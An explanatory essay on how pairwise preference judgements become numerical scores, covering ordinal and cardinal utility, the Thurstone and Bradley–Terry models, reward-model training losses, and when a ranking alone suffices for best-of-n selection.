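# Choosing among AI models with pairwise preferences over their outputs

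## What do an ordering and a utility function each say?

Developers of AI language models need to tell good output from bad, but many tasks have no answer key. A common substitute is to show a person, or another AI model, two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. A response here means one output of a model to one prompt, and a pairwise comparison is the record of one such choice. Companies and researchers collect many of these comparisons and convert them into scores, which they use to pick responses, rank models, decide which model should handle a prompt, and train new models. The conclusions these scores can support depend on how much information the choices contained. Economists and philosophers worked out a precise account of this long before language models existed.

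*Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on training language models from human feedback gives an example. An annotator (the person judging) sees two responses about the capital of France. Response A is the single word "Paris". Response B adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator picks B. In the notation of *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this choice is a triple (x, y₊, y₋) of the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer.

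That triple doesn't show whether the annotator found B far better or hesitated and chose more or less at random. It also doesn't show whether both responses were excellent or both poor, or how much this prompt matters compared with another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the pairwise comparison as a simple format that may hide intensity of preference. Some interfaces do record intensity. For its early Claude models, Anthropic used an eight-point scale from A much better to B much better. But Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

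### Orderings

If the annotator also sees a response C, which wrongly names Lyon, and prefers both A and B to it, the choices together rank B first, A second and C third. This ranking is a preference ordering, and it doesn't show how much the annotator prefers one response to another. Decision theorists build orderings from the relation "at least as good as", which allows ties, and they require the relation to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person regards at least one as at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as C, then B is at least as good as C.

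Both conditions have their critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example in which it is unclear whether a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The answer depends partly on what a preference is. If it is just whatever someone chooses, completeness holds automatically, because a person who has to choose will choose something, but if it is a judgement, the person may not have one. This matters when collecting comparisons, because an interface with no button for a tie or a skip produces an answer for every pair, including pairs on which the annotator had no view.

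The usual defence of transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money by their own choices. Suppose someone who holds A is willing to swap it for B, and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C. They make both swaps, then pay a dollar to trade C for A, which leaves them with what they started with, minus the dollar. Critics reply that different features may matter in different comparisons. Someone might compare the first and second cars on speed, the second and third on safety, and the first and third on beauty. The philosopher John Broome answers that if the comparison really changes an option, a full description of the option should include that change, and preferences over the options described this way are still transitive.

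### Numbers for an ordering

A utility function u gives each option a number, and it represents an ordering if u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when B is at least as good as A. With finitely many options, preferences can be represented this way if and only if they are complete and transitive. One way to build such a function is to give each option the number of options, itself included, that it is at least as good as. The longer answer about Paris then gets 3, the one-word answer 2, and Lyon 1.

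Counting works for any complete and transitive ordering. If B is at least as good as A, then by transitivity B is at least as good as everything A is at least as good as, so B's count cannot be lower than A's. If B is strictly better, B's count includes B itself and A's does not, so B's count is higher. Any two numbers can be compared, and their order never loops, so preferences with a gap or a loop cannot match any assignment of numbers.

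But the choice of 3, 2 and 1 was arbitrary. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 give the same order, as does any list made by applying a strictly increasing function to 3, 2 and 1. With 3, 2 and 1, the step from Lyon to "Paris" is as large as the step from "Paris" to the longer answer. With 100, 2 and 1, the extra detail is worth 98 times as much as correcting the error. That is absurd, but the annotator's choices don't rule it out. An ordering contains only ordinal information, meaning which option is better, and this stays the same under all these changes of numbers. It does not contain cardinal information, which is how much better an option is and lets us compare differences.

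Comparing averages of ordinal utilities is as unreliable as comparing differences between them, because the result can change even when the order of the options doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two pairs of options, one with utilities 2 and 4, the other with 0 and 5. With an even chance of getting either option in a pair, the first pair averages 3 and the second averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps all four options in the same order, but the second pair now has the higher average, at 5.

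More rankings of the same options do not recover the missing cardinal information. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied reward functions, which score an AI system's behaviour much as a utility function scores options. They point out that if two reward functions induce exactly the same preferences, no amount of preference data can distinguish them. They also note that this ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same outcome in the application at hand. So whether the loss of cardinal information matters depends on the decision.

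### What gambles add

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring the distances between options in a ranking by asking about gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, someone ranks three holiday destinations: Cardiff first, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. This person must choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. They will take the lottery if p is close to 1 and Bangkok if p is close to 0. If they are indifferent at p = 3/4, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 3/4. This is the lottery's expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

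The two end points were free choices. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok has to be 4, and the formula u′ = 4u + 1 converts the old scale into the new one. In general, two utility functions that fit the same preferences over gambles in this way differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant, like the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Subtracting one utility from another removes the constant, and dividing one difference by another removes the multiplier, so ratios of differences are the same on every scale. Here the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff, whatever values one chooses for the end points.

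A single question about a gamble can now distinguish between the two sets of utilities for the answers about France. Someone with utilities of 3 for the longer answer, 2 for "Paris" and 1 for Lyon would be indifferent between "Paris" for certain and an even gamble between the other two. Someone with utilities of 100, 2 and 1 would be indifferent if the gamble had one chance in 99 of producing the longer answer.

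Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s when this method works. If a person's preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine that function except for its zero point and unit. Conversely, anyone who ranks gambles by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Two of the four axioms are completeness and transitivity, now applied to gambles.

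Another condition, continuity, requires that whenever B lies between A and C in the ordering, some probability makes a gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Some people find this unreasonable because it seems to imply that they would accept some risk of death for a chance of ten dollars. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped.

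Under the remaining axiom, independence, a person's preference between two gambles should not depend on what the gambles have in common. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a user gets an answer about France or a poem about a goldfish. Someone who prefers the longer answer to the one-word answer should also prefer "longer answer or poem" to "one-word answer or poem", whatever they think of the poem.

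In the proof, continuity guarantees that every outcome is as good as some gamble between the best outcome and the worst, as it did for Bangkok. Independence then lets us replace the outcome with that gamble wherever the outcome appears as a prize. After enough replacements, even a complicated lottery reduces to a single probability of getting the best outcome instead of the worst. That probability is the lottery's expected utility, and lotteries with higher expected utility are better.

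Independence sounds harmless, but people break it, as the French economist Maurice Allais showed in the early 1950s. In a version of the Allais paradox, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 because they would rather have $2,400 for sure than risk getting nothing. They also prefer L3 to L4, because they may well get nothing either way and the bigger prize seems worth a little more risk. But L1 and L2 have the same last column, as do L3 and L4, and without that column the two choices are identical. Preferring L2 to L1 requires 34u($2,400) to be greater than u($0) + 33u($2,500), while preferring L3 to L4 requires it to be smaller, so no utility function can represent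 both preferences.

The theorem matters to AI developers because they fit a single score to human preferences and rely on the theorem to justify this. Lambert argues that essentially none of its conditions hold in this setting. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and framing, can be intransitive when the material is complex, and have many dimensions, which the score reduces to one. If Lambert is right, the theorem does not guarantee that a single utility function represents the choices, although a score might still predict most of them.

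An ordinary comparison of two responses also contains no gamble, so even an annotator who satisfied all four axioms would reveal only an ordering, and nobody could work out the utilities from it. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to produce scores, instead bases the distances between those scores on how often people choose one option over another.

### Policies, and four levels of preference

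Lotteries apply to language models as well as to holidays, because a model can give different responses to the same prompt. Researchers therefore describe a model as a policy, a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over responses. In the notation of *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), π(y | x) is the probability that the model generates response y to prompt x. For any one prompt, a policy is a lottery whose prizes are responses.

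A policy might answer the question about France with "Paris" 70% of the time, the longer answer 25% of the time and Lyon 5% of the time, while a second policy always answers "Paris". If the longer answer, "Paris" and Lyon have utilities 3, 2 and 1, the first policy has the higher expected utility, 2.2 against 2. If the utilities are 100, 99 and 1, the order of the responses is the same, but the second policy has the higher expected utility, 99 against 94.35. Whether some more informative answers make up for a wrong answer one time in twenty is a cardinal question, and it arises even with one prompt and one judge.

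Real decisions about models involve many prompts and many judges, so it matters what exactly a preference is about. There are four levels to keep apart:

| What the preference concerns | Example |
|---|---|
| Responses to one prompt | The longer answer about Paris over the one-word answer |
| Improvements on different prompts | Correcting a medical error on one prompt over polishing the style on another |
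| Whole models | One model over another, taking all their prompts together |
| The wishes of many people | One model for a group whose members want different things |

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) extends the utility theorem to preferences over whole models and derives preferences about a single prompt from them. Someone's preference on one prompt is their preference between two models that differ only on that prompt. If one model is better on some prompts and worse on others, knowing which response is better on each prompt does not settle which model is better overall. That depends on how much each improvement is worth, which a pairwise comparison does not record.

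Whitfill and Slocum consider the preference of one party, the model's developer, so they do not have to combine different people's views. Annotation data rarely come from just one person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes each annotator's choices as the product of their own unobserved reward function. Combining those functions requires more than the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides, because the theorem does not fix the zero point or unit of anyone's utility. Two travellers might have the same preferences over every holiday and every lottery, down to the 3/4, even though one would be delighted by Cardiff and the other would find it only the least bad option. Their preferences do not show whether sending the first to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok does more good than the reverse.

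Much of the difficulty with preference data comes from moving between these levels. An annotator who picked the longer answer about Paris compared only two responses to one prompt, but a developer may use that choice to decide which model a whole population should get.

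## How do pairwise choices become a numerical score?

A single choice between two responses shows which one a person prefers, but not by how much. But a person who faces the same pair several times will not always choose the same way, and how often the choice changes is a clue to how close the two options are. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone used this idea to build scales for qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he proposed that a person's impression of a specimen's excellence fluctuates from one occasion to the next. Someone comparing two specimens picks whichever makes the better impression at that moment, so the fluctuations change the choice more often when the specimens are closer in quality.

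### Utility plus random error

In modern notation, option A has a fixed utility u_A, and a judge perceives u_A + e_A, where e_A is a random error that takes a new value at each judgement. The judge picks A over B when u_A + e_A is greater than u_B + e_B, that is, when e_B − e_A is less than u_A − u_B. So the probability of picking A depends only on the difference between the utilities, and the distribution of the errors determines what probability a given difference produces.

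Thurstone chose Gaussian errors. He called the psychological scale "at best an artificial construct" and defined it as the spacing of the specimens that makes the impressions of each one Gaussian, so the Gaussian shape is part of his definition and not an empirical finding. In the simplest version of his law, which he named Case V, the errors are independent and the impressions of every specimen have the same spread. The distance between two specimens, in units of that spread, is then √2 times the Gaussian quantile of the observed proportion of preferences. If judges prefer A to B in 75% of trials, the quantile is 0.67 and the distance is 0.95.

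Errors from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right, give a simpler formula. Write w_A for e^(u_A), the strength of option A. With Gumbel errors, the chance that the impression of A is at most x is exp(−w_A e^(−x)). To find the chance that A beats B, take each value x that A's impression could have, multiply its probability density by the chance that B's impression is lower, and add up over all x:

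P(A beats B) = ∫ w_A e^(−x) exp(−w_A e^(−x)) exp(−w_B e^(−x)) dx

Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of w_A e^(−(w_A + w_B)t) over positive t, which is

P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

Dividing top and bottom by w_A puts the same formula in terms of utilities:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B))) = σ(u_A − u_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the difference is zero. This is the Bradley–Terry model, and the fitted values of u are the scores.

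Each kind of error has a psychological argument behind it. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces these arguments to work from the 1960s that treats an impression as the result of many small stimuli. The impression's distribution tends to a Gaussian if the impression is the average of the stimuli, and usually to a Gumbel if it is the strongest of them. It is hard to say which better describes someone reading two answers from a chatbot, and pairwise data cannot settle the question. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) proved that other, stranger error distributions produce exactly the same pairwise probabilities as the Gumbel, so singling out the Gumbel requires choices among three or more options.

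### Bradley, Terry and Luce

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the formula in 1952 without any theory of errors. They assumed that each item has a positive worth and that the probability of choosing an item from a pair is proportional to its worth. Bradley had come to the subject through sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and find it easier to compare two samples than to grade ten. He and Terry didn't know that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had published the same model in the late 1920s to rate chess players.

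In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the formula w_A / (w_A + w_B) for the probability of choosing A over B from an axiom about choosing from larger sets. Luce's choice axiom requires the odds of choosing A rather than B to stay the same whatever other options are available. If the axiom holds, each option's strength w can be its probability of being chosen from the full set, and the formula follows for any two options.

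*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known counterexample to the axiom. A commuter takes the car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route. The axiom requires the car and the red bus to remain equally likely, and since the two buses differ only in colour, each of the three should get a third of the trips. But nobody would expect people to drive less because a bus of another colour was added. Yellott considered a milder condition. If someone chooses among coffee, tea and milk, and a waiter then offers two identical cups of each, the chance of choosing coffee should not change. Within Thurstone's framework of independent errors, this condition alone implies that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, and the whole choice axiom follows.

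### A worked example

Suppose A beats B in 75% of trials and B beats C in 75%. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so A is three times as strong as B, B is three times as strong as C, and each gap in score is ln 3, or about 1.10. A is therefore nine times as strong as C, with a gap of about 2.20, and the model predicts that A will beat C in 90% of trials. A model with Gaussian errors would predict 91%. The two models are this close over most of their range, and *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) reports that they give very similar results in applications.

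So the model can predict the result for a pair that nobody has compared. Bradley gives a real example, a taste test of four versions of a product with 372 judgements, in which no one compared the third version with the fourth. The fitted strengths are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the third should beat the fourth 62% of the time. The fit was good on the pairs that people did compare. For instance, the first version beat the second in 28 of 140 trials, and the model predicted 24. A statistical test gave no reason to doubt the model.

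To fit scores to votes, statisticians look for the scores under which the votes would have been most probable. If i beat j c_ij times, and the votes are independent, the logarithm of their probability is, apart from a constant,

log L = Σ c_ij log σ(s_i − s_j)

where s is an option's score and the sum runs over every ordered pair. Setting the derivative for option i to zero gives

Σ_j c_ij = Σ_j m_ij σ(s_i − s_j)

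where m_ij is the number of times i and j met. The left side is the number of comparisons i won, and the right side is the number the model expects it to win. The best scores make the two equal for every option.

Now suppose people did compare A with C, and A won only 60% of the time instead of 90%. With 100 votes on each pair, A has 75 + 60 = 135 wins, B has 25 + 75 = 100, and C has 25 + 40 = 65. By symmetry, the gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C. If each gap is g, the condition for A becomes 100σ(g) + 100σ(2g) = 135, which gives g ≈ 0.49. The model then predicts 62% for A over B, 62% for B over C and 73% for A over C. Each prediction misses the observed figure by about 13 percentage points. The order of the three options stays the same, but the gaps are less than half what they were.

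Switching to Gaussian errors would not help, because any model in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference in scores, and rises with it, requires A to beat C at least as often as it beats B. Fang and colleagues give the general form of this condition, called strong stochastic transitivity. It is violated here because A beats C 60% of the time but beats B 75% of the time. Bradley writes that the model usually fitted his food and consumer data well. When it failed, he often found that one item had a characteristic the others lacked, which judges may have reacted to in the comparisons that included it. Responses from language models differ in many ways at once, and a judge could easily attend to accuracy in one pair and tone in the next.

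### What the votes leave open

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. Statisticians therefore choose a zero point by convention, for example by setting one option's score to zero or making the scores sum to zero. Doubling every score, however, would turn a predicted 75% into 90%, so the votes do determine the size of the gaps between scores, measured in a unit set by the spread of the errors.

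Votes sometimes fail to determine the gap between two scores. If A wins all 100 of its comparisons, raising its score always makes the votes more probable, so its best score is infinite. The mathematician Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the best scores are finite exactly when, however the options are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Fang and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite but also partly determines the gaps between them. The votes alone determine the size of a gap only when annotators disagree or are inconsistent. If every annotator prefers "Paris" to "Lyon" as the capital of France, the votes give only the order of the two answers and a lower limit on the gap between them.

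### Why frequencies measure distance, and when they don't

The scores contain cardinal information, which an ordering does not. Under the model, a pair that splits 90 to 10 is exactly twice as far apart as a pair that splits 75 to 25. This extra information comes from assuming that errors behave the same way for every option, so that equal frequencies mean equal distances.

Thurstone examined this assumption in the same year he published his law. Educational researchers were building handwriting scales on the principle that differences noticed equally often are equal. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) showed that this principle can fail. Suppose judges' impressions of specimens A, B and C have spreads of 2, 3 and 4.5, because B is harder to assess than A, and C is harder still. Suppose also that B is 2 units better than A, and C is 3 units better than B. With Gaussian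 errors, judges prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B equally often. Anyone who assumed equal spreads would conclude that the two steps are the same size, although the second is 50% larger than the first.

The same thing could easily happen with responses. Most annotators can check the capital of France, but few can judge a long argument about drug interactions. If one such argument is much better than another but annotators can barely tell, their votes will split almost evenly and the scores will be close. The gap is then small because the arguments are hard to judge, however much the difference between them matters.

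Errors can also be correlated, and this distorts distances in the other direction. Take two copies of the same essay, one of which has a misspelled word. A reader's opinion of the essay may change from day to day, but it changes for both copies together, and nearly every reader will pick the clean copy. The Bradley–Terry model with independent errors converts near-unanimity into a huge gap, when the actual improvement is one word. Thurstone's full law has a term for this. With x the Gaussian quantile of the observed proportion, d_A and d_B the spreads and r the correlation between the errors, the distance is

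S_A − S_B = x √(d_A² + d_B² − 2r d_A d_B)

If the spreads are equal and r is close to 1, the square root is close to zero, and even a large x gives a short distance. The full law has too many unknowns to solve because each new pair adds its own correlation, so Thurstone had to simplify it.

The shape of the error curve also affects the scores, mainly for pairs on which almost all judges agree. The table shows how far apart two options must be to produce a given split, as a multiple of the distance that produces a 75–25 split.

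| Share of votes for the better option | Gumbel errors | Gaussian errors |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 |

It takes a great many votes to distinguish a 99% win rate from a 99.9% win rate, so estimates of the largest score gaps depend least on the data and most on the choice of statistical model.

Thurstone's law originally described the errors of a single observer who judges each pair many times. He extended it to groups in which each person judges a pair once, and thought this safe unless the group was split "in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". A 75% split can come from people who all waver or from two camps that consistently disagree. The formula assigns the same gap between scores in both cases, but the meaning of a single score is much less clear in the second.

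### A few models with many votes, and pairs judged once

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts two settings where AI developers use the Bradley–Terry model with very different amounts of data. The first is the chatbot arena, where people compare answers from two language models and each model counts as a player. In the data the paper cites, 130 models received more than 1.7 million votes, so each took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. Any method needs at least on the order of N log N comparisons to recover the scores of N players from random pairings. For 130 players, N log N is about 630, so the arena has plenty of comparisons even allowing for a large constant factor.

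The second setting is the reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Here the items being compared are individual responses. Each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. If developers fitted a separate score to each response, every winner would be infinitely far above its loser, and scores from different pairs couldn't be compared. Developers also need to score new responses, which is the purpose of a reward model.

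Sports statisticians had a similar problem with teams that had played few matches, and solved it by predicting a team's strength from its features. A toy model for responses might give one weight to naming the right city and another to adding a relevant detail. Suppose annotators judge 1,000 different pairs, each once, and the two responses in every pair differ only in the added detail. If the more detailed response wins 750 times, the best weight for detail is ln 3, or 1.10. Since each pair was judged only once, the win frequency and the distances between scores come from pooling pairs that have the same features. If people like extra detail in history and dislike it in recipes, a model without a feature for the subject will learn an average weight that fits neither.

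A reward model learns its features instead of getting them from a statistician. Developers usually start from a language model, which already turns text into long lists of numbers, known as embeddings, that are similar for similar texts. They add a small layer that converts the list at the end of the response into a single score. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the training loss from the Bradley–Terry likelihood. For a prompt x with preferred response y₊ and rejected response y₋, the loss is

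−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where r is the network's score. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response is ahead by 1.10, it falls to 0.29, and if it is behind by 1.10, it rises to 1.39. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Since every response passes through the same weights, a vote on one pair also moves the scores of other responses with similar embeddings.

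The added constant is a bigger problem here because both responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores on each prompt doesn't change the loss. A response that scores 5 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt, and comparisons across prompts would fix these constants relative to one another.

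They also list the assumptions needed for the formula to describe annotation. Each response must have a true utility that is fixed and the same for everyone. Each annotator perceives it with a personal bias and always picks the response that seems better to them, so the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. The difference between an annotator's biases towards the two responses must follow the same logistic distribution for every prompt and every pair, which happens if the biases are independent and Gumbel with equal spread. This extends Thurstone's equal-spread condition to everything people ask a chatbot.

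Under these assumptions, Sun and colleagues prove that a network can recover the true reward. They also assume that a known function turns each prompt and response into an embedding of d numbers, that the true reward depends smoothly on those numbers, and that training gets close to the best fit the network allows. As the number of comparisons grows, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. The predicted differences in reward also approach the true differences over a large part of the embedding space, so the network learns the true reward there up to an added constant.

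A model may learn the reward very slowly from pairwise comparisons. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound on the error in the predicted choice probabilities shrinks like n^(−s/(s + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, s measures the smoothness of the reward, and d is the dimension of the embedding. If s and d are both 10, a hundred times as many comparisons make the bound ten times smaller. If d is 990 instead, they make it less than 5% smaller, and embeddings from large language models often have thousands of dimensions. The bound describes a bad case, and real rewards may depend on far fewer directions than the embedding has, but the bound guarantees little for a data set of ordinary size.

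Reward differences are also harder to learn when one response is almost always preferred. A small error in the estimated probability p of preferring one response is multiplied by about 1/(p(1 − p)) when converted to a reward difference. This factor is 4 when p is 50% and about 100 when p is 99%. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. They also argue that a reward model often only needs to rank responses correctly, which is easier than learning the exact differences between their rewards.

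### When no scores fit the votes

The convergence result assumes that true utilities exist. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the votes without this assumption. For each prompt and pair of responses, they take the share of comparisons in which one response beat the other. These shares fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly if and only if each response can be given a positive number so that, for every compared pair, the odds of the first response beating the second equal the first's number divided by the second's.

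Votes fit numerical scores exactly if, for each prompt, one process generates the winning response and a separate process independently generates the losing one. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first process to its probability under the second. Developers sometimes build data like this by labelling a strong model's output as preferred and a weak model's output as rejected.

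In the question about France, suppose the strong model gives the longer answer 60% of the time, "Paris" 30% and Lyon 10%, while the weak model gives them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The scores are then ln 3 = 1.10, ln 1 = 0 and ln 0.2 = −1.61. The longer answer beats Lyon in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of all pairs and loses to it in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Those odds are 15 to 1, which is also 3 divided by 0.2. The scores reproduce the odds perfectly even though no one compared the responses. The gap of 1.61 between "Paris" and Lyon reflects how much more often the weak model makes the mistake, and it would change if the developer picked a different weak model. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the gaps between scores measure how much better anyone thinks a response is.

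Training produces scores even when none fit the votes exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant, the average loss is proportional to the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the actual vote shares and the predicted ones. KL divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Training therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the vote shares. This average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so which model is closest depends on which pairs the developer chose to collect.

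The effect can be large. In the example where A beats B in 75% of trials, B beats C in 75% and A beats C in only 60%, the scores change as follows when the developer collects more votes on A against C:

| Votes on A–C for each vote on A–B and on B–C | Gap between A and B, and between B and C | Predicted share for A over B | Predicted share for A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 75% | 90% |
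| 1 | 0.49 | 62% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.24 | 56% | 62% |

People's preferences are the same in every row. If the scoring model fits those preferences, extra votes on one pair only make the scores more precise. If it doesn't fit, the extra votes shift the scores, and collecting more data in the same proportions won't correct the shift.

### How many comparisons it takes

For votes that do fit the model, Pukdee and colleagues study how well a network trained on a limited number of them will order new pairs. Their answer depends on two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the difference between the true scores of its two responses. If it is large, the network can misjudge the difference considerably and still get the order right. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons link the responses together. It is low if, for example, annotators compare essays with essays and poems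 with poems but hardly ever an essay with a poem, because the votes then give little information about how the two groups rank relative to each other.

For any threshold k, the share of pairs in the right order is at least the share with a margin of k or more, minus an error term. The error term is proportional to 1/(k² × connectivity) and typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. At that rate, keeping the error term the same takes four times as many comparisons if connectivity is halved, and sixteen times as many if k is halved. These are worst-case guarantees, so fewer comparisons may be enough in practice.

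Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with 16 items whose true scores they knew. In one experiment, they spaced the scores evenly without changing their order, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible. With few comparisons, a network trained on votes from the evenly spaced scores ordered clearly more pairs correctly than one trained on votes from the original scores. The benefit was greatest for the pairs that had been closest together and faded as the number of votes grew. In another experiment, they varied which responses appeared as losers. When the losers were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good, connectivity and accuracy both dropped, but high connectivity did not guarantee good results.

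They then chose the losing responses to maximise connectivity. This improved accuracy when the true scores were far apart but had no effect when they were close together, because the votes on each pair were nearly random. Large margins make responses easier to rank, but they also produce lopsided votes, which Sun and colleagues' result shows are the hardest to learn distances from. A developer who wants to learn both the ranking and the distances needs some pairs with large margins and some with small ones, but has to choose them without knowing the margins, because those depend on the scores the comparisons are meant to estimate.

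## When is the order of responses enough to choose well?

Some decisions depend only on the order of the scores. The simplest is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses to one prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the response with the highest score. If the three answers about the capital of France score 3, 2 and 1, the longer answer wins, and it also wins with scores of 100, 2 and 1. Any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves the choice the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, even if the gaps between its scores are badly wrong.

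A perfect ranking always identifies the best of the sampled responses, so the result depends only on which responses the model happens to produce. Among everything the model might write for the prompt, the best of n independent responses has an expected percentile of 100n/(n + 1), which is 50 for one response, 80 for four and 94.1 for sixteen.

The order of responses isn't enough to decide how many to generate. A seventeenth response raises the expected percentile from 94.1 to 94.4, and whether that justifies the extra time depends on how much better the top responses are than those just below them. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) compares plain best-of-n, which selects by rank alone, with rules that use reward values to estimate how much improvement to expect. The variant in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) also needs reward values, because it picks among the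 n responses at random with probabilities proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is the score and λ is a setting. With λ = 1, it picks the highest-scoring response 67% of the time when the scores are 3, 2 and 1, and practically always when they are 100, 2 and 1.

### Mistakes at the top of the ranking

Real reward models put some responses in the wrong order, and best-of-n is most sensitive to mistakes near the top. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true quality of the selected response as

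V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du

Here u is a response's percentile by score, from 0 to 1, and Q(u) is the average true quality of responses at that percentile. The factor n u^(n−1) is the probability density of the highest percentile among n draws. With n = 64, the highest-scoring draw is above the 99th percentile nearly half the time.

Suppose a reward model ranks all responses correctly except the worst 1%, to which it gives the highest scores. It still orders 98% of pairs correctly. A response picked at random is one of these bad responses 1% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 4 random responses is one 4% of the time, and that rises to 47% with 64 responses.

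Gui and colleagues prove that a larger n can make the choice worse only if Q decreases somewhere. This never happens if each score is the true quality plus an independent Gaussian error. If huge errors are much more common than a Gaussian allows, the highest of very many scores is probably high because of a huge error, and the quality of the chosen response falls back to that of a random one. They found such failures only occasionally in public data on several tasks, and all were in code generation. They also produced one by showing a reward model answers to maths problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256.

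Ranking accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among a moderate number of responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models in *RewardBench 2*, mainly on picking the one correct response out of four. They then had each model choose among 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.87. Accuracy was a much poorer guide to how useful a reward model would be for training. Razin and colleagues prove one reason why. Even when a reward model orders responses perfectly, training with it can be extremely slow if its scores barely separate the responses the policy is likely to give.

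### Order consistency

The Bradley–Terry model estimates distances, so a developer who needs only an order might manage with something simpler. Sun and colleagues propose order consistency as the goal. A learned reward r̂ is order consistent with the true reward r if, for any two responses 1 and 2 with different true rewards,

(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

The product is positive when both differences have the same sign, so the learned scores put every pair in the true order.

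Nobody observes the true reward, so a reward model can only be trained to agree with the annotators. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators choose the better response at least half the time, and more often when the difference is larger. They prove that a reward model which agrees with nearly all the annotators' choices then puts most pairs in the true order. But the guarantee is weak. For example, if the reward model matches 99.75% of the choices and annotators are right at least 97.4% of the time on 95% of pairs, the theorem guarantees the right order for only 70% of pairs. Support for the approach therefore comes mostly from experiments.

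Their alternative to Bradley–Terry splits every comparison into two examples, labeling the preferred response "win" and the other "loss". An ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from the prompt and a single response, and its log-odds of a win are the response's score. If the classifier labels both responses correctly, their scores put them in the order the annotator chose. The chance that the scores disagree with the annotator is therefore at most the sum of the classifier's error rates on the two responses.

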